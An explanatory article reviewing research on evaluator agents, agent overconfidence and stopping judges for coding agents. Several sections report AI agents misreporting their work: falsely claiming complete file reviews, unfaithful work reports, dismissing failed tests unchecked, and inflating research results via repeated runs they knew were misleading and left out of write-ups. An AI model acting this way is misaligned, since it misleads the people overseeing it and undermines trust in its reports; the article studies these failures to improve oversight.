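Rajasekaran gave a single agent and the full harness the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games.

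| | Single agent | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Play mode | Characters appeared but ignored the controls | The player could move and jump, with some faults |

The single agent's program looked about right until Rajasekaran tried to play a game. The code that should have connected the characters to the game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed this. The game worked in the harness's version, although the character sometimes overlapped with a platform and a high wall blocked part of the level.

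The evaluator had caught several faults. A tool for filling a rectangle placed tiles only at the two ends of the drag. The delete key needed two values to be set, but clicking an object set only one. The server misread the word "reorder" in a web address as the number of an animation frame. This last fault had passed the unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, according to *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two of Rajasekaran's colleagues (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026).

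The generator was supposed to check each sprint before handing it over, so it apparently missed these faults in its own review. This is the closest the demonstration comes to comparing the two judges on the same work. However, Rajasekaran doesn't say whether the generator tried the same actions in a browser, so the evaluator may have found more because it tested more.

For a second demonstration, Rajasekaran used the newer Opus 4.6, removed the sprints and had the evaluator check the work only after each long round of building. The agents built a music production program in 3 hours and 50 minutes for $124.70. In the first check, the evaluator found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the program had no instrument panels or visual editors for effects. In the second, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

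The evaluator's three checks cost $10.39, or 8% of the total. The two rounds of building that followed its criticism cost another $42.77, so most of the extra expense came from fixing the faults it found. The finished program worked, but Prabaker and Wilson report that the music made with it was poor. Claude could operate the controls but couldn't hear the music.

### How much the evaluator contributed

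Even in a separate context, the evaluator was lenient at first. In early runs, it found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgements he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, repeating this for several rounds before the grading seemed reasonable to him. Even then, the evaluator missed bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

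He concludes that making a separate evaluator sceptical is much easier than making a generator critical of its own work. That seems plausible, but he gives no figures for how much he tried to improve the generator's self-criticism or how much it improved.

The evaluator also became less useful as the models improved. Opus 4.6 could reliably do some tasks that had previously needed checking, and Rajasekaran calls the evaluator "unnecessary overhead" for those. It still helped with work at the edge of the model's ability, for example by finding the missing functions in the music program. Anthropic has released several stronger models since, so the tasks that justify an evaluator have probably changed again.

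This evidence is a developer's account of a few runs. Rajasekaran judged the results himself, knowing which system had produced them, and reports one run of each system on the game maker. Blind grading matters less for checking whether a game responds to its controls than for judging questions of taste. Repeated trials matter a great deal, however, because the single agent could have made about 22 attempts for $200, and one of them might have worked.

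Besides a separate judge, the harness also added a 16-feature plan, agreed criteria, browser tests and far more time. The criteria alone seem to have helped. In earlier experiments with web pages, Rajasekaran gave the grading criteria to both the generator and the evaluator. The first drafts were noticeably better than those from a model without such instructions, even before the evaluator had given any feedback. When he later tried to simplify the harness, he couldn't match its original results or easily tell which parts mattered.

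An experiment to isolate the effect of separation would give a single agent the same plan, criteria, browser and budget, and have it test its own work in the same conversation.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents overestimate their chances of success. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark related to SWE-bench with problems that typically need changes to several files. A new agent based on the same model then estimated the probability of success. It could read the code but not run it. The table gives the average estimates, with AUROC in brackets.

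| Model | Actual success | Before the work | After seeing the patch | After searching it for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average was far too high, even though each judge worked in a new context. The judges were barely better than chance at telling good patches from bad ones, whereas Khullar and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.99 for a similar judgement. Harder tasks may explain part of the difference, but the new result is another reason to doubt that such accuracy is typical.

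Seeing the finished patch didn't clearly improve predictions of success. For all three models, AUROC was slightly higher for estimates made before the work than for those made after it, but with only 100 tasks none of these differences is statistically significant. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the task required knowing the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a plausible patch, the judge raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

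The estimates made during the work are the most like a decision about whether to stop. Kaddour and colleagues asked for them after 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, but it fell for successful and unsuccessful attempts alike, and AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. A rule that abandoned work when confidence fell would therefore have ended many attempts that would have succeeded. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the work progressed.

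Telling the judge to look for bugs made it less overconfident but more than doubled the cost. GPT's estimates of success fell by almost the same amount for working patches (11 points) as for failing ones (12 points), so it got no better at telling them apart. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for failing patches, but those differences could be due to chance.

An evaluator tuned to be sceptical, as Rajasekaran's was, will catch more faults but may also reject more good work. Whoever tunes it needs to test it on both faulty and good work.

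A preference for their own patches doesn't explain the models' overconfidence either. In a small test with 25 patches per condition, GPT and Gemini both overestimated success in every condition, but only GPT favoured its own work. It rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, while Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

### When an agent's own tests pass

Much of the feedback a coding agent gets from running its work concerns whether the code runs, not whether it does the right thing. This limits the advantage the agent should have over a judge that only reads code. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent working in business software that rejected malformed commands but not poor decisions. The agent almost always reported success, including when its solution was wrong. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), GPT-5 declared its work finished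 more often than Gemini but solved fewer tasks. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every trial, but only 44% passed the project's tests. Gemini submitted patches in 70% of trials and solved 50% of the tasks.

Agents can write their own tests, but passing these is weak evidence that the code works. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build 73 software features in successive stages and ran hidden tests after each stage. In 73.8% of stages, the last test the agent ran had passed. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

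One reason is that an agent can build a misunderstanding into both the code and the tests. The researchers examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests passed and covered every requirement, but the code failed the hidden tests. In 34 of them, the specification explicitly stated the first behaviour the agent got wrong.

Agents also tended to explain away failed tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It had confirmed this by running the same test on the original code in only 23 of those cases.

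Agreeing on the tests before coding starts, as in Anthropic's harness, might catch some misunderstandings. But two copies of one model may misread the request in the same way, and *FeatureArc* didn't test such agreements.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) studied what happens when nobody corrects these mistakes. They gave ten agents sequences of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before. On average, the agents completed 95% of individual requests but only 51% of whole sequences. Some of this drop comes from accumulated failures, since 20 independent requests with a 95% success rate would all succeed only 36% of the time. But a request that started from broken code also failed about twice as often, and the agents rarely repaired earlier mistakes.

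Models were poor at finding these mistakes even as separate reviewers. When they judged finished code without knowing who had written it, they were right 53% of the time. An outside check using hidden tests was more useful. After each failed request, the researchers told the agent that verification had failed and let it attempt one repair. This raised the share of completed sequences from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. Agents fixed more of their mistakes when the message also named the failing test.

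The repairs also raised the share of sequences with a broken earlier test by 3 to 9 percentage points. A developer who asks for new software usually won't have a complete set of hidden tests. The experiment therefore shows how much a reliable verdict helps, but not how much a second model's opinion would help.

### Reports, records and results

An evaluator can judge a final report, the record of what the agent did or the finished software, and each gives it different evidence.

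| What the judge examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| The agent's final report | Work that the agent claims to have done but didn't do |
| The record of commands and results | Faults that none of the recorded tests exposed |
| The running software | Faults in functions it doesn't try, or qualities it can't perceive |

Agents' final reports are often unreliable. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files that fitted within their context windows. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one distinctive line of it, yet agents didn't open every file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The researchers detected this by comparing the reports with records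 of the agents' tool use. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that opened every file.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real programming sessions. Its checker, which compares each claim with the record of the work, caught 87% of the unfaithful claims. The same model with the same records caught 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims, so the instructions mattered as well as the evidence.

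A judge may not be able to tell whether software works even from an accurate record. In one session, an agent tested a plugin with a simulated version of the program that would use it. The test passed, and the agent said the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. A judge reading the record could have noticed that the test was too limited, but would have had to start the real program to see the fault.

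Research results raise the same difficulty. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they hadn't seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after the researchers adjusted for its slower training and excluded gains that came only from repeating runs. Even that gain seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

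Both agents reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them. Both agents also exaggerated how new the methods were. The researchers had to check each result themselves.

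The transcripts show that both models recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. The failure was therefore at least partly in reporting, and better self-evaluation wouldn't necessarily have prevented it. A judge that read only the write-ups would have had little chance of finding the problem, while one that read the transcripts could have found it without repeating the experiments.

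### Stopping conditions in coding tools

Commercial coding tools now let users have a separate judge decide when the agent should stop. In May 2026, Anthropic added a /goal command to Claude Code, its coding agent. The user writes a condition, such as "all tests in this folder pass". Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that a small, fast model reads the conversation after each turn and decides whether the condition is met, not yet met or impossible. If it isn't yet met, Claude continues, using the small model's reason for that decision as guidance.

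The small model can't run commands or open files, so it sees test results only if Claude has run the tests in the conversation. Otherwise it has to rely on Claude's description of its work. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose a measurable result, state how Claude should prove it and list anything that must not change. Users can also set a limit, such as 20 turns. The small model usually costs very little compared with the main one. The documentation gives no figures for how often the small model stops work at the right time.

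OpenAI gives similar advice for its Codex agent, telling users to name one stopping condition and the commands or files that will prove progress. In Claude Code, users can also replace the small model with a script that checks the condition after each turn. The script doesn't have to rely on the agent's account, but its result is only as reliable as its tests. Passing tests meant little when agents wrote their own, so it is safer to use tests that someone else wrote and the agent can't edit.
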